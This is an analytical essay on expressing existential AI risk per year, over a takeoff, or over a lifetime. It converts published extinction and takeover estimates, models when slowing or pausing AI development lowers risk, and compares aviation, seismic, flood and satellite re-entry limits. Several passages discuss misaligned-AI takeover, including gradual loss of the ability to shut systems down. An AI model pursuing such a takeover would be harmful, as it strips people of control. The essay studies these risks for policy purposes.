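The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh writes about "accumulative" AI risk, in which many smaller harms from AI could erode a society's resilience until a shock it would once have survived brings it down. This differs from cumulative risk, a total that grows even when the hazard is constant and society is as resilient as ever. On Kasirzadeh's account, the hazard itself would rise over time because of the damage already done.

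### The units of published estimates

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within the next few decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report on his interview with the Guardian. A month earlier, the BBC had asked him about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic and had put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hinton replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

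Other estimates refer to different events and periods. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan cites both as lower alternatives to the 75% used in the takeoff papers. Paul Christiano, who once led language model alignment at OpenAI, tied his estimate to an event. Fortune (2023) quotes him as giving up to "a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after" AI systems reach human level.

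The table converts the estimates to yearly risks using the method given earlier, with "the next few decades" counted as 20 to 40 years.

| Estimate | As stated | Yearly risk if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20% over the next few decades | 0.3–1.1% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | about 10% within ten years | 1.0% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% by 2100 | 0.4% |
| Christiano, 2023 | up to 50% shortly after human-level AI | needs a date for human-level AI |
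| Surveys of AI researchers | medians of 5–10% | needs a period |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 75% over an 18-month takeoff | 60% |

Yearly figures can mislead because they assume a constant hazard, which suits a state risk but not a one-time transition. If Hinton's 10% per decade is a lasting rate, the risk over fifty years is 41%. But if he means that building something smarter than people carries a 10% risk, and that it will be built within ten years, the fifty-year total is still about 10%.

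Hinton probably means something closer to the one-time risk. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or fewer. Spreading the same 10% over ten years instead of thirty triples the yearly risk, from 0.35% to 1.05%. That increase would come entirely from expecting powerful AI sooner, not from thinking it more dangerous.

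The estimates also concern different outcomes, so converting them to the same unit of time would not make them fully comparable. Hinton and Coxon were talking about extinction, while Samotsvety and the AI Futures Project estimated the chance of a takeover, which people might survive. Christiano separately gave a 10% to 20% chance of a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead.

The 60% in the last row applies only once a takeoff is under way, so it is not a forecast for next year. Suppose someone accepts both Hinton's 10% for the decade and the 75% chance of takeover in a full-speed takeoff, and thinks AI can kill everyone only through such a takeoff. If every takeover led to extinction, they would have to put the chance of a full-speed takeoff within ten years at only about 13%. Many people who worry about AI would find that too low.

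### Seventy-five per cent in eighteen months

The 75% comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating American AI companies that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of a takeoff and the difficulty of aligning AI, and it offers the numbers "for the sake of example". In the example, independent assessors judge that a full-speed takeoff would last 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They think that requiring companies to show that their systems are safe could reduce the risk to about 40%.

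A 75% risk is a cumulative hazard of 1.39, which is a 7.4% risk each month if spread evenly over 18 months. The group turns the 40% into roughly 1% a month for each of three companies, which also fits 18 months. If the regime made the takeoff last 30 months, the same 40% would allow each company only about 0.6% a month. The group acknowledges that an even spread is a simplification, since the early months might be less risky than the later ones.

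Gan assumes, without measurements to support it, that half of the hazard comes from the state and half from the steps. Each half is a cumulative hazard of 0.69, which alone would give a 50% risk, so the chance of surviving both is 25% and the total risk is 75%. If, for illustration, six new models appeared during the takeoff and each one's gain in capability added a similar amount of risk, the 75% would be made up of about 3.8% a month from running the systems and 10.9% for each new model.

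In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months. Compute, the supply of computing power, grows eightfold over the period, and better models speed up the research that produces their successors. As a result, capability takes about 15 months to cover the lower half of the scale and only three months to cover the upper half. Gan also assumes that the hazard for each unit of capability is nine times as high at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The monthly hazard starts at about 0.5% and rises until a month at the final rate would carry a 70% risk.

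How the risk is spread over time affects how much people can learn from the early months. If the 75% were spread evenly over the 18 months, the chance of getting through the first 15 would be about 31%, so a quiet 15 months would be mildly reassuring. In Gan's scenario the chance is 71%, and people who got through those 15 months would still face a 65% risk in the last three.

It is also hard to date the catastrophe. The AI Futures Project notes that a takeover would probably happen in many small steps. A company's chief executive could lose the ability to switch off the company's own data centre well before a billion people died, and governments might lose the power to intervene in between. An observer who waited for the deaths would record a safe month even though the outcome was already beyond anyone's control.

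Gan's scenario stops counting risk once capability reaches 1, which assumes that the danger ends there. This could happen if, for example, an expert-level AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. Whether to expect this is a separate question.

### What slowing down does

The earlier example had a state hazard of 0.5% a month for 18 months and a total step hazard of 0.10. Together they gave a cumulative hazard of 0.19 and a 17% risk. If the takeoff takes 36 months and nobody learns anything useful in the extra time, the state hazard adds up to 0.18, the step hazard is still 0.10, and the risk rises to 24%. If people instead learn enough about safety in the extra time to halve every hazard, the cumulative hazard falls to 0.14 and the risk to 13%.

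Other combinations of state and step hazard give the same 17% at full speed but respond differently to delay.

| Hazard at full speed | 18 months | 36 months, nothing learned | 36 months, every hazard halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state (0.19) | 17% | 32% | 17% |
| Mixed (0.09 state, 0.10 step) | 17% | 24% | 13% |
| All step (0.19) | 17% | 17% | 9% |

A single figure for the total risk is therefore not enough to decide whether to slow down. In the mixed case, doubling the time lowers the risk only if learning cuts the hazards by more than about a third. If all the hazard comes from the state, learning has to cut it by more than half. If it all comes from the steps, any learning that cuts the hazard lowers the risk.

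Gan's scenario assumes quite fast learning, with each month of safety research at the usual effort removing 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan obtained this rate by treating the AI Futures Project's 40% regime as a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff. Holding the first model for a year adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because that model is not very dangerous. The year's research then cuts the hazard of the takeoff itself from 1.39 to 0.49. Together these give a cumulative hazard of about 0.51, which corresponds to the 40% risk. The 8.3% is thus derived from an illustrative judgement and offers no independent support for slowing down.

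If research stays that productive, delay is very valuable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three laboratories that race through the takeoff in 18 months, at a 75% risk, with the same laboratories under a common limit on research, which stretches the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the risk to 4.1%. The extra 51 months of learning would make the final system's state hazard about one eightieth of what it is at full speed. But that requires safety research to keep yielding the same proportional gain every month for nearly six years, and early lessons to keep protecting much stronger systems. Either assumption could fail.

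Slowing AI development can increase the risk if research yields nothing. Gan considers a rule that cuts the share of compute going to capability research from 50% to 7.7%, which extends the takeoff to 30 months. With no learning, the rule raises the 75% risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the systems spend longer at every level of capability. Requiring companies to use 21-month-old models for their AI research would raise the risk by 16.8 points, because most of the delay would come late, when the state hazard is highest.

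Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains that a complete pause, unlike a slowdown, stops the step hazard. The state hazard continues at the frozen level of capability and falls as safety knowledge grows. The effect depends heavily on when the pause starts. In the scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory then spends less time at each of the most dangerous capability levels. The advantage disappears for pauses that begin after about month 13, when the systems that the laboratory must keep running are already much more dangerous.

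This benefit depends on fast steps being no more dangerous than slow ones. If hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, the rush after a pause could cancel the gain, and a steady slowdown would look better. Suppose that doubling the speed quadruples the monthly step hazard. Doubling the length of the takeoff in the mixed example would then halve the total step hazard to 0.05, and the risk without any learning would be 21% instead of 24%. That is still higher than the 17% at full speed, because the exposure lasts longer.

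The AI Futures Project favours slowing down late in the takeoff. It argues that the danger of going too fast is greatest then, and that smarter AI systems could do much more of the safety research, so each extra month would be worth more. Gan also finds that late delay does well when safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, or when the danger continues after the takeoff. When research is equally productive at every stage, moving compute into safety research early is more reliable. People who disagree about when to slow down may therefore be disagreeing about whether a dangerous AI can be a good safety researcher.

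Economists have reached a similar conclusion about technology in general. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) treats state risk and transition risk separately. Gan credits it with showing that faster development can lower the total risk when standing still is not safe, though the paper begins from the common view that concern for the long term should favour slower development. The background risk of nuclear war or pandemics is a reason for haste in the same way as the state hazard of AI itself. The strength of this reason depends on the size of the background risk, and at 0.1% a year an extra 18 months adds only 0.15 percentage points to the total.

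### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that Hinton's figure has no basis in science or research, and that being stated by a scientist does not make it scientific. Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction but conveying that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. As 凤凰网 reports the exchange, the two men disagree less than they seem to. A number meant as a warning can be a good reason not to get into the car, but it is a poor basis for dividing by 120 months and comparing the result with a legal limit.

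The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Their argument has considerable merit. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. The formal models do not fill the gap, since all four of Gan's papers start from the same 75% and are no help to someone who doubts that figure. Forecasters can show skill at predicting elections or product launches, but a good record on common events is weak evidence that they can predict one that has never happened. Hinton himself told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

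In the same interview he called it "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if we know too little to trust an estimate of 10%, we also know too little to trust an estimate of 1% or a claim that the risk is negligible. A government that lets companies train stronger models is already treating the risk as low enough to accept, whether or not it writes down a number. Hellman made the same point about nuclear war in his reply to Cerf. Unreliable estimates are a good reason not to set precise limits that depend on them, but they don't justify carrying on as before.

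Some conclusions hold even if the risk estimates are far off. Gan reran the main scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and the amount of safety knowledge needed to meet a limit on risk did not change, as long as the limit was lowered in proportion. The same is true of the slowing example. If every hazard in it were ten times smaller, the risk would be 1.9% at full speed, 2.8% after a slowdown with no learning, and 1.4% if the extra time halved every hazard. Learning would still have to cut the hazards by about a third for the slowdown to reduce the total risk. That threshold depends on the split between state and step hazard, which the published estimates don't include.

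## How do safety rules in other fields choose the period?

Engineers and officials have set numerical limits on rare disasters for decades, and they too have often started from rough estimates. Each limit applies to a unit, such as a flight hour, a year, fifty years or a single event, so the total risk it allows depends on how many units go by. In some fields, people chose an acceptable total and worked back to a limit for each unit. In others, they picked a limit that seemed small, and nobody worked out the total until much later.

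### One in a billion per flight hour

A failure in an airliner's systems that would normally destroy the aircraft must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The figure goes back to the 1960s, when the British aviation authority was certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the British reasoning. The British put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of those came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. The systems of a new aircraft should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight hours.

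That limit, one in ten million, covered all system failures together. The British found it impractical to check, because they would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the risks. Instead, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred "failure conditions" that could destroy it, such as the loss of all flight controls, and limited each one to an equal share, one in a billion.

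Dividing the total this way is sound because small risks add, but the figure of 100 conditions was a guess. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all at the limit, would have three times the intended risk. The FAA may also accept a calculated figure up to three times too high as "on the order of" one in a billion.

A limit per hour puts no cap on the number of crashes, which depends on how many hours people fly. The FAA deals with this in words. It wants manufacturers to show that they do not expect the failure to happen to any aircraft of that type during the working life of the whole fleet. Whether one in a billion per hour achieves this depends on the size of the fleet:

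| Illustrative fleet | Total hours | Chance that one given condition at the limit ever occurs | Expected crashes if 100 conditions are all at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 aircraft, 20,000 hours each | 400,000 | 0.04% | 0.04 |
| 500 aircraft, 60,000 hours each | 30 million | 3% | 3 |
| 5,000 aircraft, 60,000 hours each | 300 million | 26% | 30 |

The number matches the words in the first row, which is roughly the scale of Concorde, but not in the last. Few people would say they do not expect an event that has a 26% chance of happening, and the FAA certainly does not intend to accept thirty crashes.

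Real fleets do much better than the last column because most failure conditions are far less likely than the limit allows. The FAA also requires that no single failure can destroy an aircraft, however unlikely that failure is, and it rejects a favourable calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen. It says that the figures are not targets for the accident rate, and that it has kept them since Concorde because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. The figures have therefore lasted partly because regulators could check them against a long record of flights.

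The FAA assesses each aircraft type separately, although it aims for no such failure on any airliner. Each new type therefore gets its own risk allowance, so the total allowed risk across all airliners grows with the number of types as well as with the hours flown.

### Earthquakes over fifty years

Building codes usually state earthquake risk over a long period. Many require engineers to design for ground shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about a 1 in 475 chance each year. Fifty years is a common guess at the life of a building, though the engineers who introduced the figure into American provisions in the 1970s treated it as a convenient choice. The chance that a building will collapse in that time should be lower than 10%, because most buildings can survive somewhat stronger shaking than the code requires.

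This reserve protects people much better in some places than in others. In coastal California, the shaking that has a 2% chance of occurring in 50 years is only about 1.5 times as strong as the shaking that has a 10% chance. In parts of the central and eastern United States, where large earthquakes are rare but have happened, it can be several times as strong. Two buildings that met the same 10% standard could therefore have very different chances of collapsing.

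American code writers responded in the late 1990s by basing their maps on shaking with a 2% chance in 50 years, or about one in 2,475 a year. In 2010 they switched to a target for collapse itself, which the national standard sets at a 1% chance in 50 years for an ordinary building. Engineers work back from that target to the strength the building needs. Near some major faults, a cap on the required strength allows a higher risk. A building that meets the target has about a one in 5,000 chance of collapse each year, and about a 2% chance over a century.

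Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a yearly rate that comes from a total, but the total is for one building. A city with 10,000 buildings at the limit should expect about 100 collapses in 50 years, mostly in one earthquake rather than at two a year. The standard for a single building doesn't measure how likely that earthquake is to overwhelm the city's hospitals.

### The 1% flood

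The American flood standard is a yearly figure. Federal maps mark the land that has at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, and since 1973 owners of buildings there have needed flood insurance to get a federally backed mortgage. Officials chose 1% as a compromise between a standard based on more frequent floods, which would have left too many people exposed, and one based on much rarer floods, which would have imposed costs they thought unreasonable.

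The 1% yearly flood standard was not derived from a total over a longer period. The 26% chance of a flood during a 30-year mortgage became a popular way of explaining it afterwards, and few people would have proposed that chance as a safety target. It is also the lowest 30-year chance for any home inside the marked flood area. A house on lower ground with a 5% yearly chance has a 79% chance of at least one flood in 30 years.

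Both totals assume that the yearly chance stays the same. If it rose steadily from 1% to 2% over the life of the mortgage, because of heavier rain or more paving upstream, the 30-year total would be about 36%. The standard also doesn't depend on how much people build on the land. If a town doubles the number of houses in the marked area, the chance of a flood doesn't change, but the expected damage roughly doubles.

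The Dutch took a different approach after a 1953 flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The mathematician David van Dantzig compared the cost of raising the dikes with the expected losses from flooding over all future years, giving less weight to later ones. His work informed the decision to design the dikes of central Holland for a water level with a one in 10,000 chance of being reached in any year, or about 1% over a century. This standard is a hundred times stricter than the American one, which is reasonable because a failure in central Holland would flood an area with much of the country's population and economy.

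### One in 10,000 per falling object

When a satellite or rocket stage falls out of orbit, pieces of it can reach the ground. Since 2001, US government guidelines have set a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that each falling object will kill or seriously injure someone. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American commercial satellites, applies the same limit to each satellite. The US Air Force waived the limit for 37 of the 66 launches that companies conducted for it between 2011 and 2018, because compliant rockets would have cost too much.

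The limit applies to each object separately, so the total risk depends on how many fall. Wilde (2014), in *Public Risk Criteria and Rationale for Commercial Launch and Reentry*, used the total to justify the limit. Wilde, an FAA official, was presenting a space safety association's recommendations to a United Nations committee. He said that one in 10,000 for each launch or re-entry came to about one casualty in 50 years worldwide, and that it equalled the risk that 100 airliner flights pose to people on the ground. The American limit was already thirteen years old, so he was defending an existing figure. He also mentioned an annual goal of 0.003 expected casualties, or about one in 330 years, which 30 missions at the limit would reach.

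One casualty in 50 years is an average of 0.02 a year, which is the expected total from about 200 launches and re-entries a year if each is at the limit. The table gives the totals for larger numbers of launches and re-entries, and the limit needed to keep to one casualty in 50 years.

| Re-entries a year | Expected casualties a year at one in 10,000 each | Limit per object that keeps the total at one in 50 years |
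|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 1 in 1 million |
| 200,000 | 20 | 1 in 10 million |

Companies now launch satellites in constellations of thousands and replace them every few years. Ailor (2020) warned that large debris might cause up to one casualty every ten years. He noted that test ranges had yearly limits, but nobody had discussed any for constellations.

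Congress then asked the FAA to study the problem. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023) estimated 0.072 expected casualties on the ground in 2021, more than three times Wilde's total. It projected about 0.6 a year by 2035, or roughly one person killed or injured every two years. At that rate, the chance of at least one casualty in a given year is about 45%. The FAA also estimated a 0.07% yearly chance that debris would bring down an aircraft, which comes to about 2% over 30 years if it stays constant.

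The risk to any one person is tiny. If 0.6 casualties a year are spread over about eight billion people, each person's chance is around one in 13 billion a year, or about one in 170 million over an 80-year life. The FAA argued that this individual risk is the better measure because casualties from space debris are so rare. But a government that expects somebody to be hit about every two years may reasonably care about the total as well.

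SpaceX, whose Starlink satellites accounted for more than 85% of the projected risk, objected. In a letter reported by SpaceNews, its engineer David Goldstein called the analysis "deeply flawed" and said that Starlink satellites burn up completely. He complained that the FAA's contractor, the Aerospace Corporation, had relied on a 23-year-old NASA study of Iridium satellites, which were not designed to burn up. That study found about one surviving piece for every 100 kilograms. He also said that the satellite counts were out of date because companies had since cut 7,518 of the 54,902 planned satellites.

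The out-of-date counts matter least, because they are about 16% too high while the projected rise in risk is more than eightfold. The Aerospace Corporation said it had used the operators' 2021 plans, ABC 17 News reported. Goldstein also criticised the analysis for leaving out Chinese constellations, but including them would raise the total.

The dispute over how much of a satellite burns up matters much more, and SpaceX had some evidence on it. By October 2023, 358 Starlink satellites had left orbit, and nobody had reported debris from them on the ground. For satellites of nearly 300 kilograms each, the Iridium figure would predict about a thousand surviving pieces, some 300 of them on land. People could easily overlook small pieces of metal in remote places, but the lack of reports suggests that the Iridium figure is too high for Starlink. The Aerospace Corporation replied that data on what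 survives are scarce, because satellites come down at random all over the world, and said it was reviewing its figures with SpaceX.

The FAA had conceded that the increase in risk would be minimal if no Starlink debris survives. Removing 85% of the projected 0.6 casualties a year leaves about 0.09, or one casualty in eleven years. This is still more than four times Wilde's total, and much of it comes from the rocket stages that carry satellites into orbit, which Goldstein's letter did not discuss.

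In January 2026, SpaceX applied to launch up to a million satellites as orbiting data centres, and the FCC (2026) opened the application to public comment. The Secure World Foundation's *Comments on SpaceX’s Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) objected that a constellation could meet every per-satellite limit and still defeat the purpose of those limits. If all million satellites re-entered, each with a one in 10,000 risk of a casualty, the expected toll would be 100 casualties. Since each satellite lasts five years, that is 20 a year, as shown in the last row of the table. This is an upper bound, because many of the satellites might burn up completely and SpaceX may send some into orbit around the Sun instead.

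### Two years, five years or thirty

National risk registers list the disasters a government thinks it should prepare for. They don't set limits on risk, but the period they use affects which dangers look serious. The UK's National Risk Register estimates the likelihood of accidents and natural disasters over five years, and of deliberate attacks over two, since attackers' intentions and abilities can change quickly. The lowest of its five bands is for likelihoods below 0.2%. In the US, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires officials to report expert estimates of the cumulative risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years, and to forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten.

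A short period works well for a steady risk, because anyone can convert the result to a longer period, but it works badly for a rising one. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.01% today and doubles every five years. The chance over the next five years is 0.07%, which falls in the lowest British band. Scaling that up to 30 years gives 0.4%, but the true chance is about 4% over 30 years and about 50% over 50 years.

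Officials update the register regularly, so it would eventually show the rise. In this example the five-year figure passes 1% after 20 years, but by then the risk over the following 30 years is already 49%. Whether the warning comes too late depends on how long it takes to prepare. A government can stockpile medical masks in a few months, but it may need decades to negotiate a treaty or replace a dangerous industry.

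British officials have a reasonable case for short periods, because an estimate for the 2050s is largely guesswork and ministers need to decide what to pay for now. They also analyse slow-moving "chronic" risks separately from the register, which covers sudden events, but that analysis does not give chronic risks a likelihood that people can compare with those of floods or terrorist attacks. A 30-year period is better for spotting a trend, but in the example it would still leave out more than nine-tenths of the 50-year risk, because the steepest rise comes after year 30.

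### Limits per event and limits on the total

Limits per event are popular partly because they are easy to apply. A satellite company can work out before launch whether its design complies, without knowing what its competitors plan. The FAA listed several problems with a yearly cap on total risk. Officials would have to decide whether the first applicants could use the whole allowance or everyone would get a share, and whether to count a satellite in the year it launches or the year it re-enters, which may be hard to predict. The FAA also has no authority over satellites that foreign companies launch from abroad. When the FCC asked for views on regulating total risk, companies with large constellations tended to prefer limits per spacecraft, and those without them preferred a limit on the total.

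A cap is still possible despite these difficulties. Wilde noted that Santa Barbara County in California limits each chemical facility to about 0.0022 expected casualties a year, or one in about 450 years, unless there is substantial evidence that the benefits outweigh the danger. The limit stays the same however many shipments or reactions the facility handles. Because each site gets its own allowance, the county doesn't have to divide one among them, but the total risk can still rise if companies open more sites.

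There is also a good argument for letting the total grow. Twice as many flights carry roughly twice as many passengers, and each passenger runs the same risk as before, so twice as many crashes would not mean the limit had failed. The argument is weaker for satellites, because a person hit by debris may never have used the service. It also assumes that every accident leaves the rest of society able to carry on.

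A limit per hour or per object is easiest to defend when someone has derived it from an acceptable total and an estimate of the number of hours or objects. If that number grows tenfold, the limit has to become ten times stricter to keep the same total. The British authority divided its allowance among a hundred failure conditions, but not among the hours that airlines would fly. Airlines later flew far more than they had in the 1960s, and the old limit remained adequate because aircraft turned out much safer than it required. Regulators could see that from the accidents that happened, and could have tightened the limit if the record had been worse.

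## Should acceptable risk be judged per year, over a lifetime or over all time?

Regulators can correct a safety limit for aircraft after a few accidents. Because a limit on existential risk can't be corrected this way, whoever sets it has to choose beforehand the right period for judging the risk.

Suppose two options differ only in their risk of existential catastrophe. Option A carries a total risk of 10%, spread evenly over the next ten years, and no risk after that. Option B carries a 0.1% risk every year without end.

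| Period from now | Cumulative risk under A | Cumulative risk under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.05% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 10% | 1.0% |
| 80 years | 10% | 7.7% |
| 105 years | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 years | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000 years | 10% | 99.995% |

B is safer over the next year, the next decade or an 80-year life. The total risks are equal after about 105 years, when 0.999^n falls to 0.9, and from then on A is safer by a growing margin. People who agree on every figure in the table can still disagree about which option is acceptable, because they judge the risk over different periods.

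### A limit on each year

The case for judging risk year by year is mostly practical. The people in charge this year have some control over this year's risk but very little over what their successors will do in the 2090s. A yearly limit also stops them from using up an allowance meant for a much longer period. Under a limit of 10% per century, a government could take the whole 10% in its first decade, as in option A, and promise that later governments would take none.

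A cap of 0.5% a year would rule out A, whose risk is about 1% a year while it lasts, and permit B, whose yearly risk is a fifth of the cap. But humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years of B. The cap limits how fast the total risk grows, and the total then depends on how long people keep taking the risk.

Someone might defend B by saying that 0.1% is too small to worry about. This sets a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a risk is ignored. Regulators of chemicals and food commonly use such thresholds. According to the University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*, American agencies frequently use an added risk of one in a million over a 70-year lifetime as the threshold.

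### Cutting a risk until it disappears

Any risk falls below any threshold if people divide time into short enough periods. This splitting problem arises when somebody keeps the "one in a million" and forgets the "over a 70-year lifetime". Option A's risk is about one in 35,000 per day, which is above the threshold, but just under one in a million for any 50 minutes. A person who asked every 50 minutes whether the next 50 were safe enough to ignore would answer yes about 105,000 times in ten years, while running a 10% risk of catastrophe.

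Stating the threshold as a rate easily fixes this version of the problem. One in a million over 70 years is about one in 70 million a year, so halving the period also halves the threshold. But a rate doesn't stop people from splitting a risk by its source. In a country of 300 million people, a chemical exactly at the agencies' threshold would harm about 300 people over a lifetime. A thousand such chemicals would harm about 300,000, and each would still count as negligible.

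Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, concluded that thresholds are harmless or helpful in most cases, but that the risk a threshold permits can drift far from the stated level. He recommended judging a threshold by the whole portfolio of risks that builds up as officials apply it over time, rather than by how reasonable it looks in any single case.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made a more general argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which lists the neglect of very small chances among five "mistakes in moral mathematics". One of his examples is voting, where a tiny chance matters because the outcome affects so many people. He cites an estimate that a voter in a large, closely fought American state has about one chance in 100 million of deciding a presidential election. The United States then had about 200 million people, so the expected benefit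 of a vote is twice the average benefit to each American of having the better president. The vote is worth casting if that average benefit is more than half the burden of voting.

Parfit's other example is closer to yearly risk. He imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Each reactor component might then have a one-in-a-million chance every day of causing a catastrophe by failing. With many reactors and many components, he says, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon. He gives no figures for the plants, but 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each would run that risk a million times in ten days, making the chance of at least one catastrophe 63%. Parfit accepts that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it affects a very large number of people or when they will take it a very large number of times. A yearly risk of extinction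 meets both conditions.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, go further and argue that thresholds for negligible risk have no place in rational decision-making. They first observe that no single probability could be negligible in every case. Another philosopher had written that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible, but in a world of 10^20 people, that risk to each person would be expected to kill 100 million. Any threshold must therefore depend on how many people face the risk, which raises the question of whether to apply it locally or globally.

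Suppose each town may ignore a one in 10,000 chance that a new chemical will kill one of its residents. If 50,000 towns use the chemical and each ignores the risk, the chance that it kills at least one person somewhere is more than 99%. A sensible threshold would not let people ignore a nearly certain death, so Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that officials would have to apply it to the combined risk to the whole population, over all the years to come, from this chemical and every other that anyone is likely to introduce. Nobody can do that calculation, and requiring it would defeat the purpose of the threshold, which was to spare people the effort of analysing small risks.

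They have a separate objection to ignoring small risks completely. Two playground paints could cost the same and work equally well, except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, an official who follows the rule must treat the paints as equally good, although one is plainly better. The official would also have to treat a free measure that halved the risk in option B as no improvement.

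### What defenders of thresholds reply

Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defended thresholds below which risks can be ignored as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". People do have to leave some risks out of their assessments. Lundgren and Stefánsson themselves acknowledge Mumpower's point that if tiny risks are much more expensive to remove than larger ones, ignoring them may lead to the same decisions as a full comparison of costs and benefits.

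*Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) considers adding a condition about knowledge to the principle, so that the quality of the evidence matters as well as the size of the probability. Such a condition would be sensible, since a one-in-a-million estimate based on thousands of tests deserves more trust than one based on a guess. But it wouldn't solve the splitting problem, because the risks from Parfit's components would still add up even if engineers knew the daily failure rate perfectly.

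Another philosopher, Martin Smith, tried to solve the splitting problem directly. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, describe his example of a house that may contain either of two types of asbestos, each with a probability of one in 20,000. If the threshold is one in 15,000, the owner may ignore each type separately but not the combined risk of one in 10,000. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal enough, meaning that they would need a special explanation. A bus journey that takes twice as long as usual needs one, such as a breakdown, but an unlucky poker hand doesn't, even if it is less likely. Abnormality doesn't add up as probability does. Finding at least one type of asbestos is just as abnormal as finding the less abnormal type, so it no longer matters how the owner divides the risk.

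Lundgren and Stefánsson object that the worst dangers are often the most abnormal. An extreme concentration of radon, a radioactive gas, is both more abnormal and more deadly than a moderate one, so Smith's rule could permit a householder to ignore the extreme case. The rule also has a problem with long-run risk. If abnormality doesn't accumulate over the years, a catastrophe at some point in the next 10,000 years is no more abnormal than a catastrophe in whichever of those years it would be least abnormal. Somebody who may ignore the danger in each year may then ignore it for all 10,000. Smith's rule avoids the splitting problem by making repetition irrelevant, but repetition is the whole reason to worry about option B.

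Giving up thresholds also has a drawback. Someone who gives every probability its full weight, and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be, has to prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of an enormously long happy life to the certainty of another hundred years, even though taking the gamble would almost certainly mean dying at once. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Ignoring small probabilities avoids this result, but Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that it makes people's choices depend on how they describe the world, and leaves them indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

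People can judge the risks from AI without settling this dispute, because the yearly equivalents of the published estimates run from 0.3% upwards, thousands of times higher than any level that regulators treat as negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson also distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may consider a drug's serious side effects and accept them because the expected benefit is large. A government could accept a risk of 0.1% a year in the same way, provided that it had first considered what that risk adds up to. Whether the benefits would be large enough is a separate question.

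### What each person can object to

A lifetime is a less arbitrary period than a year, since people usually live for many years. The argument for using it comes mainly from contractualists, philosophers who hold that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. They consider each individual's complaint separately, so many small complaints don't add up to a big one. Johann Frick has defended a version for risky policies, in which a person's complaint depends on her prospects before the outcome is known. Those prospects cover her whole life, so they should be judged over a lifetime.

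The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also focuses on the individual, but for a different reason. He rejects weighing total risks against total benefits because it can let one group bear the danger while another gets the benefit. He thinks that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A regulator who followed Hansson would have to consider all the risks a person faces together, so a company couldn't excuse its contribution by pointing out how small it was.

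For most hazards, such as falling satellites, the risk to one person is far smaller than the chance that somebody somewhere is harmed. But extinction would kill everyone alive, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens during their lifetime.

Under this standard, everyone alive today does better with option B, unless they expect to live for another 105 years. A 70-year-old with ten years left faces a 10% risk under A and 1% under B. For a baby born today who would otherwise live to 80, the figures are 10% and 7.7%. But a child born three years from now would be slightly safer under A over her lifetime, and one born after the decade would face no risk under A and 7.7% under B. A vote held today would therefore go to B unanimously, because everyone who would be safer under A is too young to vote or not yet born.

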